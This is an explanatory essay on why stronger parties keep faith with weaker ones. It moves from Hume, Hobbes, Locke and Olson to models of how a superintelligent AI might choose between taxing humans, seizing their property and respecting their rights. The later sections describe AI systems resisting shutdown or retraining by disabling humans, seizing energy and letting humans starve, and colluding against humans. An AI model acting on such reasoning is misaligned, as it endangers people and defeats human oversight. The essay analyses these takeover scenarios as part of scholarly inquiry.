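# Why a stronger party might keep honoring property rights and contracts with weaker ones

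## What property and contracts protect, and against whom

Property is the set of rules that determine who controls which things, and a contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Both protect people against thieves and customers who do not pay, as most people recognize, but they also protect a farmer against a great landowner, a small supplier against a large company, and a citizen against the state. One party is stronger than another if it could take what the other holds and the other could not stop it. The stronger party can abuse that position through expropriation, which is taking property without the holders' consent and without full compensation, or through repudiation, which is refusing to carry out a contract or pay a debt that it is able to honor. Stronger parties have done both many times, but they have also held back many times, and political philosophers and economists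 have long argued about why they do.

### Possession and property

A person possesses a thing when it is under her physical control. She owns it when other people have a duty to leave it to her, wherever it is. A thief possesses the bicycle he stole, but it still belongs to the person he took it from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) breaks the usual title to a physical object into four parts: a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others use it, and a power to transfer the whole title. The right to exclusive possession matters most for a weak owner, because it means that everyone else, including people who could easily take the object, has a duty not to trespass on it or take it away.

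The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why people need such a duty in *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He sorted the goods a person enjoys into three kinds. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of the mind. Others can destroy the advantages of the body but, Hume thought, gain nothing by it. Slavery is an awkward case for that claim, since a master does profit from another person's strength. Others can carry off external possessions and enjoy them undiminished, and there are never enough to satisfy everybody, so people left to themselves hold them insecurely. Hume defined property as only those "goods, whose constant possession is established by the laws of society".

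### Promises, contracts and enforcement

A contract is a promise, or set of promises, for which the law provides a remedy if broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) takes this definition from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. A friend who promises a lift from the airport and stays at home has probably done wrong, but no court will hear the case. Common-law courts mostly enforce promises that form part of a bargain, in which each side promises or does something in return for the other's promise.

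When one party breaks a contract, courts usually award the other enough money to leave him as well off as if it had been performed. Suppose a seller agrees to supply goods for $4 that the buyer expects to resell for $10, and then delivers nothing. The court awards the buyer $6, or $10 if he had already paid. Even a buyer with no power of his own can collect, but only if the seller cannot ignore the court's orders.

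The same holds for property. Suppose an elderly widow rents a room to a strong young man, who then stops paying, refuses to leave and begins to treat the house as his. She is too weak to remove him, so she obtains a court order, and officers evict him. The officers provide the force that protects her house, so she does not have to supply or hire it herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes private property as a system in which individuals make decisions, but the public upholds those decisions with public force and at public expense.

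The officers, though, could take the widow's house more easily than the lodger could. If they tried, she might appeal to a higher court or to the government, which is stronger still. Eventually these appeals reach a party that nobody else can compel.

Thomas Hobbes thought there had to be a party strong enough to enforce agreements. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". A small band of people cannot give its members security, he argued, because a few extra men on the other side are enough to decide the fight. A large crowd cannot do so either unless someone directs it, because its members disagree about how to use their strength and so cancel one another out. People must therefore confer all their power on one man or one assembly, which can frighten everyone into keeping their agreements. This protects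 the widow from the lodger, but it protects neither of them from the sovereign. The subjects make their covenant with one another rather than with the sovereign, and once they have handed over their strength, nobody is left who can hold the sovereign to anything.

Where no third party has the power to enforce rules, they can last only if the parties do not gain by breaking them. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) defines a self-enforcing agreement as one that each side continues only as long as it believes it is better off continuing. No outsider decides whether a violation has occurred or how much damage it did. The injured side's only recourse is to end the agreement, so each side weighs the gain from cheating against the future benefits it would lose.

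Hume had described something similar in the *Treatise*. He reasoned that I leave your goods alone provided that you leave mine alone, and that you see you have the same interest. Two men rowing a boat keep stroke in this way without having promised each other anything, and he believed that languages and the use of gold and silver as money developed the same way. Both accounts assume that each side has something to lose if the other stops cooperating, so a rower who could move the boat just as fast alone would not have this reason to keep stroke.

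### What animals have, and what they lack

Many animals leave one another's territories alone, even though they have no courts. The biologist John Maynard Smith modeled this with a rule he named "Bourgeois", under which an animal fights if it is the owner and gives way if it is the intruder (Maynard Smith 1982, *Asymmetric games*). Once nearly every member of a population follows the rule, no individual gains by breaking it, even if owners are no stronger than intruders and don't value the territory more.

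It is less certain how often real animals follow a pure convention of this kind. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, saw little doubt that prior occupancy settles contests without a serious fight, and thought that any extra value of the territory to its owner was usually irrelevant. The 2023 review *Game theory in biology* agrees that owners tend to win, but says this is probably because they are better fighters or want the place more. An experiment on speckled wood butterflies had seemed to favor the convention. A researcher netted a male that held a patch of sunlight on the forest floor, waited until another male had moved in, and released the first, and the new occupant won every time. In later field observations, however, the returning male typically recaptured his patch. If the review is right, much of what looks like respect for ownership among animals is respect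 for strength or determination, and a weak owner could not rely on it.

A model by the political scientist Tilman Hartley puts numbers to the weak owner's difficulty. In Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, an individual can obtain a thing worth *v* at a cost *c*, and can then fight, at a further cost *f*, anyone who demands it. If those who demand win a proportion *P* of the fights, a holder who resists gets on average

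(1 − *P*)*v* − *f* − *c*

from each encounter with one of them. The practice of keeping what one was first to hold survives only while this sum is above zero. Let *v* be 10, *c* be 2 and *f* be 1, figures chosen only for illustration. With evenly matched fighters (*P* = 0.5) the holder comes out 2 ahead. When the challenger wins four fights in five the holder is 1 behind, and against a challenger who always wins, resistance loses whatever the prize is worth.

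According to Hartley, human property works differently. People seldom keep what they take from the environment. Under what he calls titled property, they pass it on to whoever holds the legal title, who may never have touched it and may be unable to defend it.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book about the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that human society recognizes no legal rights or protections for animals beyond those that reflect human values and tastes. A robin may keep every other robin out of a garden, but it has no legal title to the garden and no claim of its own against a householder who cuts down the hedge. A law against cutting hedges in the nesting season would help the robin, but people would have passed it for their own reasons and could repeal it.

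### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume thought that weakness alone would be enough to keep a creature from owning property, even if it could argue, keep accounts and understand a promise, as robins cannot. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he tried to show that justice, by which he chiefly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He imagined circumstances in which it would have no use. If people had everything they wanted in abundance, or if each cared for all the others as much as for himself, nobody would think of dividing things into mine and yours. In a shipwreck or a starving city, people would seize what they needed to live, and nobody would call it a crime.

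Hume then imagined a species living among us that could reason but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could not resist us or make us feel its resentment, even under the worst provocation. He argued that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no right or property against us. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he wrote, and only our kindness would limit what we did to them. In his view, society presupposes some degree of equality, whereas here we would simply command and they would obey. Rules to restrain the strong would serve no purpose, because the strong would never suffer any inconvenience from using their power.

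Hume thought this was plainly the position of humans toward animals. He then gave two human cases that fit less well. Europeans, he said, were tempted by their superiority over the native peoples of America to imagine themselves in the same position, and they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Humanity was the only check Hume had left to the weak, and it failed in his first human example. In his second, men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, and men had the bodily force to keep this up as long as they stayed united. Yet Hume thought women were commonly able to break up the men's confederacy and share in the rights of society. He attributed this to their charm, which is a weak explanation, but he was right to notice that "the strong" are usually a number of separate parties, some of whom may have reasons to side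 with the weak.

Hume's argument also has a gap, because he moves straight from the creatures' powerlessness to the uselessness of giving them property. Yet later in the same section he writes that people ought to keep what they produce because this encourages industry, and ought to carry out their contracts because this secures mutual trust. Neither purpose requires the producer to be able to fight back. If creatures that could not resist worked harder when they were sure of their harvest, their masters would have a reason, on Hume's own terms, to let them keep at least some of it. That reason would disappear if the masters had no use for anything the creatures could make, or could get just as much out of them by force.

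### What the strong ought to do, and what they will do

A natural-rights theorist would reject Hume's argument at a much earlier step. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people could own things before any government or convention established ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke begins with each person's ownership of himself and his labor. By working on something that nature left in common, he joins his labor to it and makes it his, so long as he leaves "enough and as good" for others. If Hume's creatures can reason, and they clear and plant a field, a Lockean has good grounds to say that the field is theirs however weak they are, and that a stronger being who takes it has robbed them, even if he never suffers for it.

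Hume thought it a gross fallacy to speak of property before explaining the social rules that create it. Before those rules exist, on his view, Locke's laborer has at most a strong wish that others would leave his field alone. Philosophers still disagree about whether Locke or Hume was right. Settling that question would help establish what the strong owe the weak, but the weak also need to know what the strong will do.

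Locke's theory gives little reason to expect that a stronger party will respect a weaker one's property. In his account, people who already own their goods by right set up governments to protect them, which they would hardly need to do if the right were protection enough. The powerful also tend to decide how a right applies. Locke himself doubted whether indigenous hunters and nomadic peoples could count as owners of the land they roamed.

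Moral beliefs influence people, including powerful ones. Officers, judges and voters who are convinced that the widow has a right to her house may defend it even when doing so is against their own interests, and arguments like Locke's help to convince them. Her security then depends on their beliefs. A stronger party that believed otherwise, or did not care about right and wrong, would need a different reason to leave her alone.

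Self-interest might give a stronger party a reason to honor the property and contracts of weaker ones. It may expect to gain more from years of the weaker party's work, trade or lending than from a single seizure. It may also need secure property in its dealings with its equals, and fear that breaking the rules against the weak would undermine them for everyone. Or the rules may already be in place, with so many plans and expectations depending on them that changing them would do the stronger party more harm than the seized property is worth. The main objection to these reasons is that the strong can keep the rules among themselves and exclude the weak, as people have done with animals.

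For most of history, the stronger and weaker parties were rulers and their subjects, or empires and the peoples in their way. When the weaker party was another species, humans were the stronger one. Superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every task, would make humans the weaker party, with too little power for their resentment to matter. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi argues that humans could still be safe. He argues that many AI systems would need stable property rights among themselves and would hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing humans, even once human labor was worth nothing and people lived as rentiers, off property rather than work. The economist Robin Hanson has likened people in that position to retirees. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such systems could respect one another's property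 and ignore everyone else's.

Unlike the robin or Hume's creatures, humans already hold property titles, are parties to contracts, and control the courts. Assadi expects this to give them considerable protection if AI systems develop gradually within that legal order and come to depend on it. He concedes that it would give them none against a single system that overtook everyone else within days.

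## Keeping faith to gain more later: the case from repeated dealing

A man who could take his weaker neighbor's whole apple crop might take only a few baskets a year, so that she has a reason to keep tending the trees. Hume did not consider this motive when he imagined creatures too weak to resist us.

### Bandits who settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this motive. He got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when the leaders of armed bands conquered territory and made themselves its lords. These warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the roving bandit White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. Olson wondered why they would prefer a thief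 who stayed to one who soon left.

Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next band would take it. Where such bands keep passing through, people stop producing, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect from the same people every year. If he takes only part of their income, they have a reason to work and save, and he ends up with more than he could get by plunder. For the same reason, he forbids anyone to murder or maim his taxpayers, and he pays for peace and other public goods as long as they add enough to the income he taxes. Olson called this second kind of bandit stationary, and his stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

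This interest limits what the ruler takes, but the limit can be high. Suppose a country would produce 100 if nobody taxed it, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A 10 percent tax brings in 9, a 50 percent tax brings in 25, and a 90 percent tax brings in 9 again. A selfish ruler therefore chooses 50 percent. Output falls to 50 and his subjects keep 25, which leaves them much better off than under anarchy, though much worse off than if they owned what they make. Olson thought the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had collected all the revenue they could.

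A ruling group takes less if it also earns a living in the economy it taxes. In Olson's example, the tax rate that brings in the most revenue is one-third, and at that rate the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat loses a third of that, or one dollar, in other tax receipts, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that earned a third of the country's market income would lose another dollar from its own earnings, so it would stop at a lower rate. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority with market earnings always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns enough of the market income, it redistributes nothing. A weak party should therefore prefer a strong one that works and trades alongside it to one that lives on tribute.

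The ruler must also expect to stay in power long enough to collect the later gains. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it will yield in the time he has left. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. If we ignore any preference for having money sooner, a ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by leaving it with the miller, since he would collect 160 in tax. One who expects to last five years would collect only 40, so he gains more by seizing it.

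Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state". He thought a stationary bandit was more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf hunting elk. But a rancher keeps cattle only while that is the most profitable use of his land, and he decides when to slaughter them. Olson's theory gives the strong a reason to keep the weak productive, but the weak get secure property only if that is the cheapest way to keep them productive.

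### Sanctions, flight and patience

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this reasoning to superintelligence in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to make them, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. Thompson then removes the humans' defenses one at a time.

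At first the humans have a government that can recover stolen zinc and punish the thief, for instance with fines or by cutting off electricity and computing power. The AI would gain most by stealing with impunity, but it prefers trade to theft followed by punishment, so it will trade if it expects the humans to punish theft. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting the theft pass. If they would lose 10 from the theft, the AI has to take seriously a sanction that would make them lose 4, and it can ignore one that would make them lose 15. Like the lodger in the widow's house, the AI can do harm here, but it is not yet the stronger party because somebody can still stop it.

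Next, Thompson supposes that the AI has become too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Humans can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory, where they will lose less than if they stayed and were robbed of everything. The local AI then has a reason to skim, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less. He acknowledges that it would not work if the rivals colluded. It would also fail if the property were something like farmland, which its owners cannot take with them.

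Whether the AI takes a moderate amount each period or takes everything at once depends on how much it values future gains. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything now, *T* its gain each period from taking moderately, and *s* its gain in each period after it has taken everything. Let δ, its discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, it values a gain of 100 next period as much as a gain of 90 now.

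If it takes moderately forever, it gets *T* now, δ*T* next period, δ²*T* in the period after that, and so on. These add up to

*T*/(1 − δ).

If it takes everything at once, it gets *S* now and *s* in every later period, which comes to

*S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Moderation pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), and rearranging that gives the condition

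δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by holding back, and the denominator is how much its income would fall after it took everything.

Suppose that *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI will then choose moderation only if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. This is not very demanding, since an investor with that discount factor would want a return of about 50 percent a period before agreeing to wait. At a discount factor of 0.9, moderation is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.5, moderation is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

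In Thompson's third case, a single AI dominates, or several collude, and the humans have nowhere else to go, so they have no moves left in the game. The AI chooses between taxing them and taking everything. The same condition applies, because people who have lost everything produce little zinc. The AI therefore has what Olson called an encompassing interest in their output. Thompson expects it to be patient enough to tax, because it has no natural lifespan and can be restored from a backup.

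But a long life makes the AI patient only if it also expects to stay in control. An AI that expects a 50% chance each year of losing its position to a rival, or of being replaced by its makers, has a discount factor of at most 0.5, however long it could live. It is like Olson's autocrat with a short reign, and with the figures above it takes everything.

### When patience does not help

So far *s* has been low, because the zinc was worth little to the AI without people to produce it. Thompson assumes throughout that *S* is greater than *T*, which is greater than *s*. This is reasonable if the strong want only what the weak will make in the future, but less so if they want land, a mine or a power station that they could run themselves.

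Suppose the AI can run the seized assets well enough to earn 50 a period from them, while *S* and *T* stay at 100 and 40. The condition then requires a discount factor of at least 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 550 and moderation is worth 400. At 0.99, they are worth 5,050 and 4,000. Patience now makes things worse for the weaker parties, because a more patient AI gives more weight to the extra 10 it would earn in every future period.

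The protection weakens well before it disappears:

| Gain per period after a total taking (*s*) | Discount factor needed to protect the weak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | none is high enough |

Thompson concludes that full predation happens only if the humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also impatient. But on these figures, even a perfectly patient AI can turn to full predation if it gains at least as much from the property alone as from leaving the owners in place and taking a share.

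The weak may also become less useful over time, which Thompson's constant *T* does not allow for. In an example with *s* again at 10 and the discount factor at 0.9, *T* might start at 40 and fall by a fifth every year as the AI finds other ways to get what it wants. Taking everything is worth 190 whenever the AI does it, so waiting a year loses the AI 19. It will wait as long as a year's moderate taking brings in more than 19. It collects 40, then 32, then about 26, then about 20. In the fifth year it would collect only about 16, so it takes everything, after four years of good treatment that would have reassured its victims.

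Even where patience protects people, it may not protect their property. Thompson's dominant AI never buys anything, because it always gains more by taxing than by trading, and he describes the tax as a kind of theft for which humans get nothing in return. He argues that the same logic would apply if the AI enslaved humans, so a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the slaves' output enough. He offers this as some reassurance against gratuitous cruelty, but it also means that the condition on the discount factor can hold whether humans are taxed owners or well-kept slaves.

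Thompson does give one reason why a dominant AI might go further and grant something like property rights. Rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more, and an AI could do the same by fixing its tax schedule, capping its share, or promising due process before it takes anything. If people believed the AI would keep its word, they would produce more, and the AI might gain more from the extra output than it gave up. But with no court above the AI, only the output it would lose by breaking its promise could make that promise a credible commitment, so once again the humans must be productive enough to be worth keeping.

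### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same people and none expects to be there next year. Olson would predict plunder. Thompson explains how it might be avoided by drawing on *Trading with Bandits*, a 2007 article by the economist Peter Leeson that models banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

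The humans move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. So they produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can still take the little they have, or it can ignore them and do something else, which Thompson assumes is worth more to it. Its third option is to pay them now for zinc that they will produce later. Let *E* be what it gains from this trade, *I* what it gains from ignoring them, and β its discount factor for the time between payment and delivery. It will pay in advance if β*E* is at least as large as *I*, that is, if

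β ≥ *I*/*E*.

If the trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring the humans is worth 30, the AI pays in advance as long as β is at least 0.6. The humans deliver because the AI would otherwise take what they had to recover the debt. They are better off than at subsistence, and the AI is better off than if it had robbed them, because the zinc had not yet been produced and so could not be stolen.

The argument is ingenious because it gets honest trade out of a single meeting between parties of very unequal strength. It also explains why a weak party might do well to keep few valuables where a strong one can reach them. But Thompson's game ends when the humans deliver, so the AI has no chance to take back its payment. It would want to if the payment was something durable, like machinery. Humans paid in food they had already eaten would be safer. The game also doesn't let the AI make humans work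 by threatening to hurt them, as slave owners have done.

People who depend on this protection also become worth robbing if they build up much wealth. It does nothing for those who already own land, buildings or savings, because a stronger party can take these without waiting for anyone to produce them.

### From one fight to many contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also rely on future gains, but they start from two parties that could each destroy the other. They point out that under current law an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and courts and police will back the company. A capable system with such goals will want to prevent this, if necessary by disabling humans in general.

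They illustrate the result with hypothetical payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. So both attack, and each gets a third of what peace would have given it. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

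A treaty would not solve the two sides' problem, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue and there might be no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that humans give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could make either side pay if it didn't do its part. In their example, each side gains only 3 from each exchange, far less than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. But because an attack ends the game, a side that attacks gives up all later exchanges. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001.

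This count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein are wrong to write that including it would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per exchange, a gain of 3 repeated forever is worth only 300 today, so no number of exchanges will reach 5,000. The factor would have to be above 0.9994. That may still be realistic, since humans and AIs could make thousands of contracts a day and would hardly discount between one and the next. In yearly terms, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 values a steady income at ten times its annual amount, so it will prefer trade to a seizure worth 5,000 if the trade brings in more than 500 a year.

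Even when trade is worth more than attack, peace is not assured. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better to attack too and get 1,000 than to wait and get nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think granting rights early, while humans could still dominate AIs and have something to lose by being generous, would help convince AIs that humans mean to cooperate.

They are mainly concerned with AI systems of "moderate power", which might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying. Losses from fighting matter a great deal to such systems. In one example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 percent on average from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent.

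A clearly weaker party can expect much less from a peaceful division. Suppose the AIs would win 95 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 2 percent of what is at stake. They could expect about 93 percent from fighting, so no peaceful division could leave humans with more than about 7 percent. If the AIs were certain to win and war would damage nothing, fighting would get them everything, and only the value of future trade could give them a reason to hold back.

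Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. Israelis who took part in an experiment that let them trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This is fair support for the claim that people who profit from one another fight less. But the trading partners in these studies usually had an army, a state or a vote, and the researchers measured violence and political attitudes, so the findings provide little evidence about how a party that could take everything would treat a partner that could not resist.

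### Comparative advantage and its limits

All these arguments assume that the strong want something the weak can provide, which is not always true. Olson writes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI that could copy itself at will, with each copy a better worker than any human, might have just as little use for human labor.

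Thompson's answer, in a footnote, is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than humans at producing zinc, it would do better to leave the zinc to them if it could spend the time on more valuable work, such as designing molecular-scale machines. Salib and Goldstein explain the principle with a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes a full hour but charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her, even though Alice is faster.

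Alice hires Betty to do her taxes because there is only one Alice and her time is limited. If she could copy herself for an afternoon, doing her own taxes would cost only what it cost to run the copy. If an extra copy of an AI cost ten cents a day to run and could do everything a human worker does, nobody would pay the human more than ten cents a day. Betty would still have a comparative advantage in something, but she could not live on her wages. If it took any trouble to explain the job to her, wait for her to finish and check her work, nobody would hire her at all.

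Salib and Goldstein recognize that an AI can copy itself, but they reply that copies need computer chips and electricity, and that one of these may be scarce. If chips are scarce, the cost of using a copy for routine work includes the value of the better work its chips could have done, which could be far more than ten cents. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips might pay them well to maintain its servers. If energy is scarce, the argument fails, because humans need energy too and the AI would use less of it by doing the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

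A shortage of chips also gives the AI a reason to build more of them. Each new chip factory would make human help less valuable and use more of the power, land and materials that humans need. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy problem, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and be short of chips again. That is possible, but human wages would then depend on whether the shortage of chips or the shortage of energy lasted.

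A further difficulty would remain even if human labor kept some value. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain by trading, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking. Suppose a woman lives on a plot of land and does work worth 40 a year to an AI. If the AI could earn 50 a year by covering the plot with solar panels, it would do better to take the land and lose her work. With these same figures, the weaker party was unprotected however patient the stronger one was.

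Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them incidentally, for example through pollution, and that humans could perhaps pay it to stop. The payment would have to be something the AI wanted and could not more easily take, which is hard to find if it already has everything it needs. The AI might still have reasons to leave human property alone, even if humans were of no use to it. For example, other powerful parties might react badly, or, as Assadi argues, the AI might need secure property in its own dealings with those parties.

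## Keeping the rules because the strong need them among themselves

Retired people in rich countries own houses, shares and savings, and many no longer work for pay. Younger people could outvote or overpower them, yet they do not take everything the retired own. Olson's stationary bandit, who spares his subjects because of what they will produce, would have little reason to spare these retired people. One explanation is that younger people hold their own property under the same laws and don't want to weaken those laws. If that is right, a weak owner could be safe among stronger parties even if she were of no use to them.

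### A country to retire in

Robin Hanson applied this idea to intelligent machines in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He had recently attended a workshop where most of the two dozen experts agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. He asked readers to imagine being forced to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they already knew and liked, a demand for their skills, cheap goods, and little danger of theft or violence. They would be unlikely to look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or to choose one by its answers to a survey about values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about the demand for her skills but would still want the rest.

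Hanson thought that humans living beside vastly more capable robots would be like retirees, with few skills to sell and mainly needing the robots to respect their property. He expected the robots to do so if they kept the peace among themselves with the same law that they used with humans. In such a rich economy, a modest income would let humans live comfortably, even if they were not central to it.

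*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. That is surely true, but somebody would have to build such an AI and make sure its successors wanted the same thing. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a comment on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson argues that even attempting this would take very strict controls. He thinks it would be easier to enforce contracts under which older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to stay loyal to them. He expects that once courts had enforced such contracts for long enough, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would stop being honored too.

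The comparison with retirement doesn't explain why a country's inhabitants go on protecting its retirees, because the traveler chooses a country that already does. Hanson took this up the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, after readers had asked why robots would not exterminate humans. He accepted that everyone outside a small group could always agree to rob or kill its members. But this would be hard to organize, so the group would have to own enough to make the effort worthwhile. Doing it once would also make it easier to do again, and each of them would have more reason to fear becoming a victim. Hanson quoted his 1994 essay, in which he wrote that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be killed next week.

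Suppose a group owns 1 percent of everything, and everyone else seizes it and divides it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber becomes about 1 percent richer. If the robbery also gives him a risk of more than 1 percent of losing everything in a later round, he would have done better to leave the group alone. On these assumptions, robbery pays only if it raises each robber's risk of ruin by less than the victims' share of total wealth. If the group owned half of everything, robbing it would pay even at a 49 percent risk. Useless owners are therefore safer when they own little, but if the robbers are certain there will be no later round, even 1 percent is worth taking.

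Retirees are weak evidence that this kind of fear protects anyone, because most people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another reply to Hanson, makes this point and suggests looking instead at people whom the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals, certain foreigners and hated minorities. It suggests that even they usually fare much better than they would without law, but presents this as a suspicion based on little research.

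### Why the other states leave Alaska alone

Assadi uses Alaska as an example. Its wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win if the Alaskans fought back. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but he thinks they hold back mainly because a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. People in other states would wonder whether they were next, and they would work and invest less. There would then be less to buy with the seized wealth, as happened in Soviet Russia under War Communism.

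Assadi describes secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. In a coordination game, each party does best by doing what it expects the others to do, and a focal point is the solution they expect one another to choose. He thinks even an AI that wanted only paperclips could accept existing property rights, since it could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but it could not take the world by itself, and a failed revolution would leave it with fewer paperclips.

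In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan objected that Alaska was a poor comparison. Alaskans would put up some fight, and any other American can easily imagine being in their place. In an economy where AIs did all the useful work, humans who produced nothing would not put up a fight, and the AIs could not easily imagine being in their place. The AIs could exclude everyone who was no longer useful while still protecting the rest.

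Assadi replied that the AIs on the useful side of that line would not stay there. Suppose the economy contains several generations of AI, and the oldest AIs are only a little more useful than humans. They earn wages and buy property, but one day newer AIs will do everything better, and the old ones will have property and no work, like the humans now. If they have helped to establish that others may rob the useless, they will have no protection once they are useless themselves. Any AI that expects to become obsolete therefore has a reason to object to such robbery.

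Filan found this plausible as long as AI kept improving, but he wondered what would happen once designs could get no better. Assadi answered that fashions and ways of doing business might still change, so an AI suited to one fad would lose its work when the next arrived. Filan also suggested that AIs might be built for easy upgrading and so never fall behind. Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought this would be harder because human brains did not evolve to be upgraded.

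A last generation of AIs would cause more trouble than either of them suggested. With no successors to fear, it could rob all the others. If the generation before it knew this, that generation would expect to lose its property whatever it did, and would gain nothing by sparing the humans. Each earlier generation could reason the same way, back to the first. The fear of being next therefore restrains AIs only while none of them can tell which generation will be the last, and only if each believes that its treatment of the weak will affect how stronger AIs later treat it.

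People do not always reason so far ahead. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for his lines about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, but he turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a lesson that attacks on rights tend to spread, though Niemöller learned it only after the attacks had reached people close to him.

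Filan raised a similar doubt about humans and animals. If people expect to live beside stronger AIs, they might stop killing pigs to set a good example, but on the whole they have not. Assadi answered that animals do not respect any such rule themselves. He added that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that more capable ones are coming. But people who work on the risks of AI have thought about them a lot, and Filan's impression was that most of these people are not vegetarians.

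### If weaker AIs refused to work

Assadi thinks that even AIs confident that they would never become obsolete would have to consider the AIs that worked for them. In an example of Filan's, the most capable AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent, and humans do none. If the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher pay to make up for the danger. If their wages were 40 a year and they asked for a tenth more, the robbery would cost the strongest AIs 4 a year, and they would gain only if the humans' property brought in more than that.

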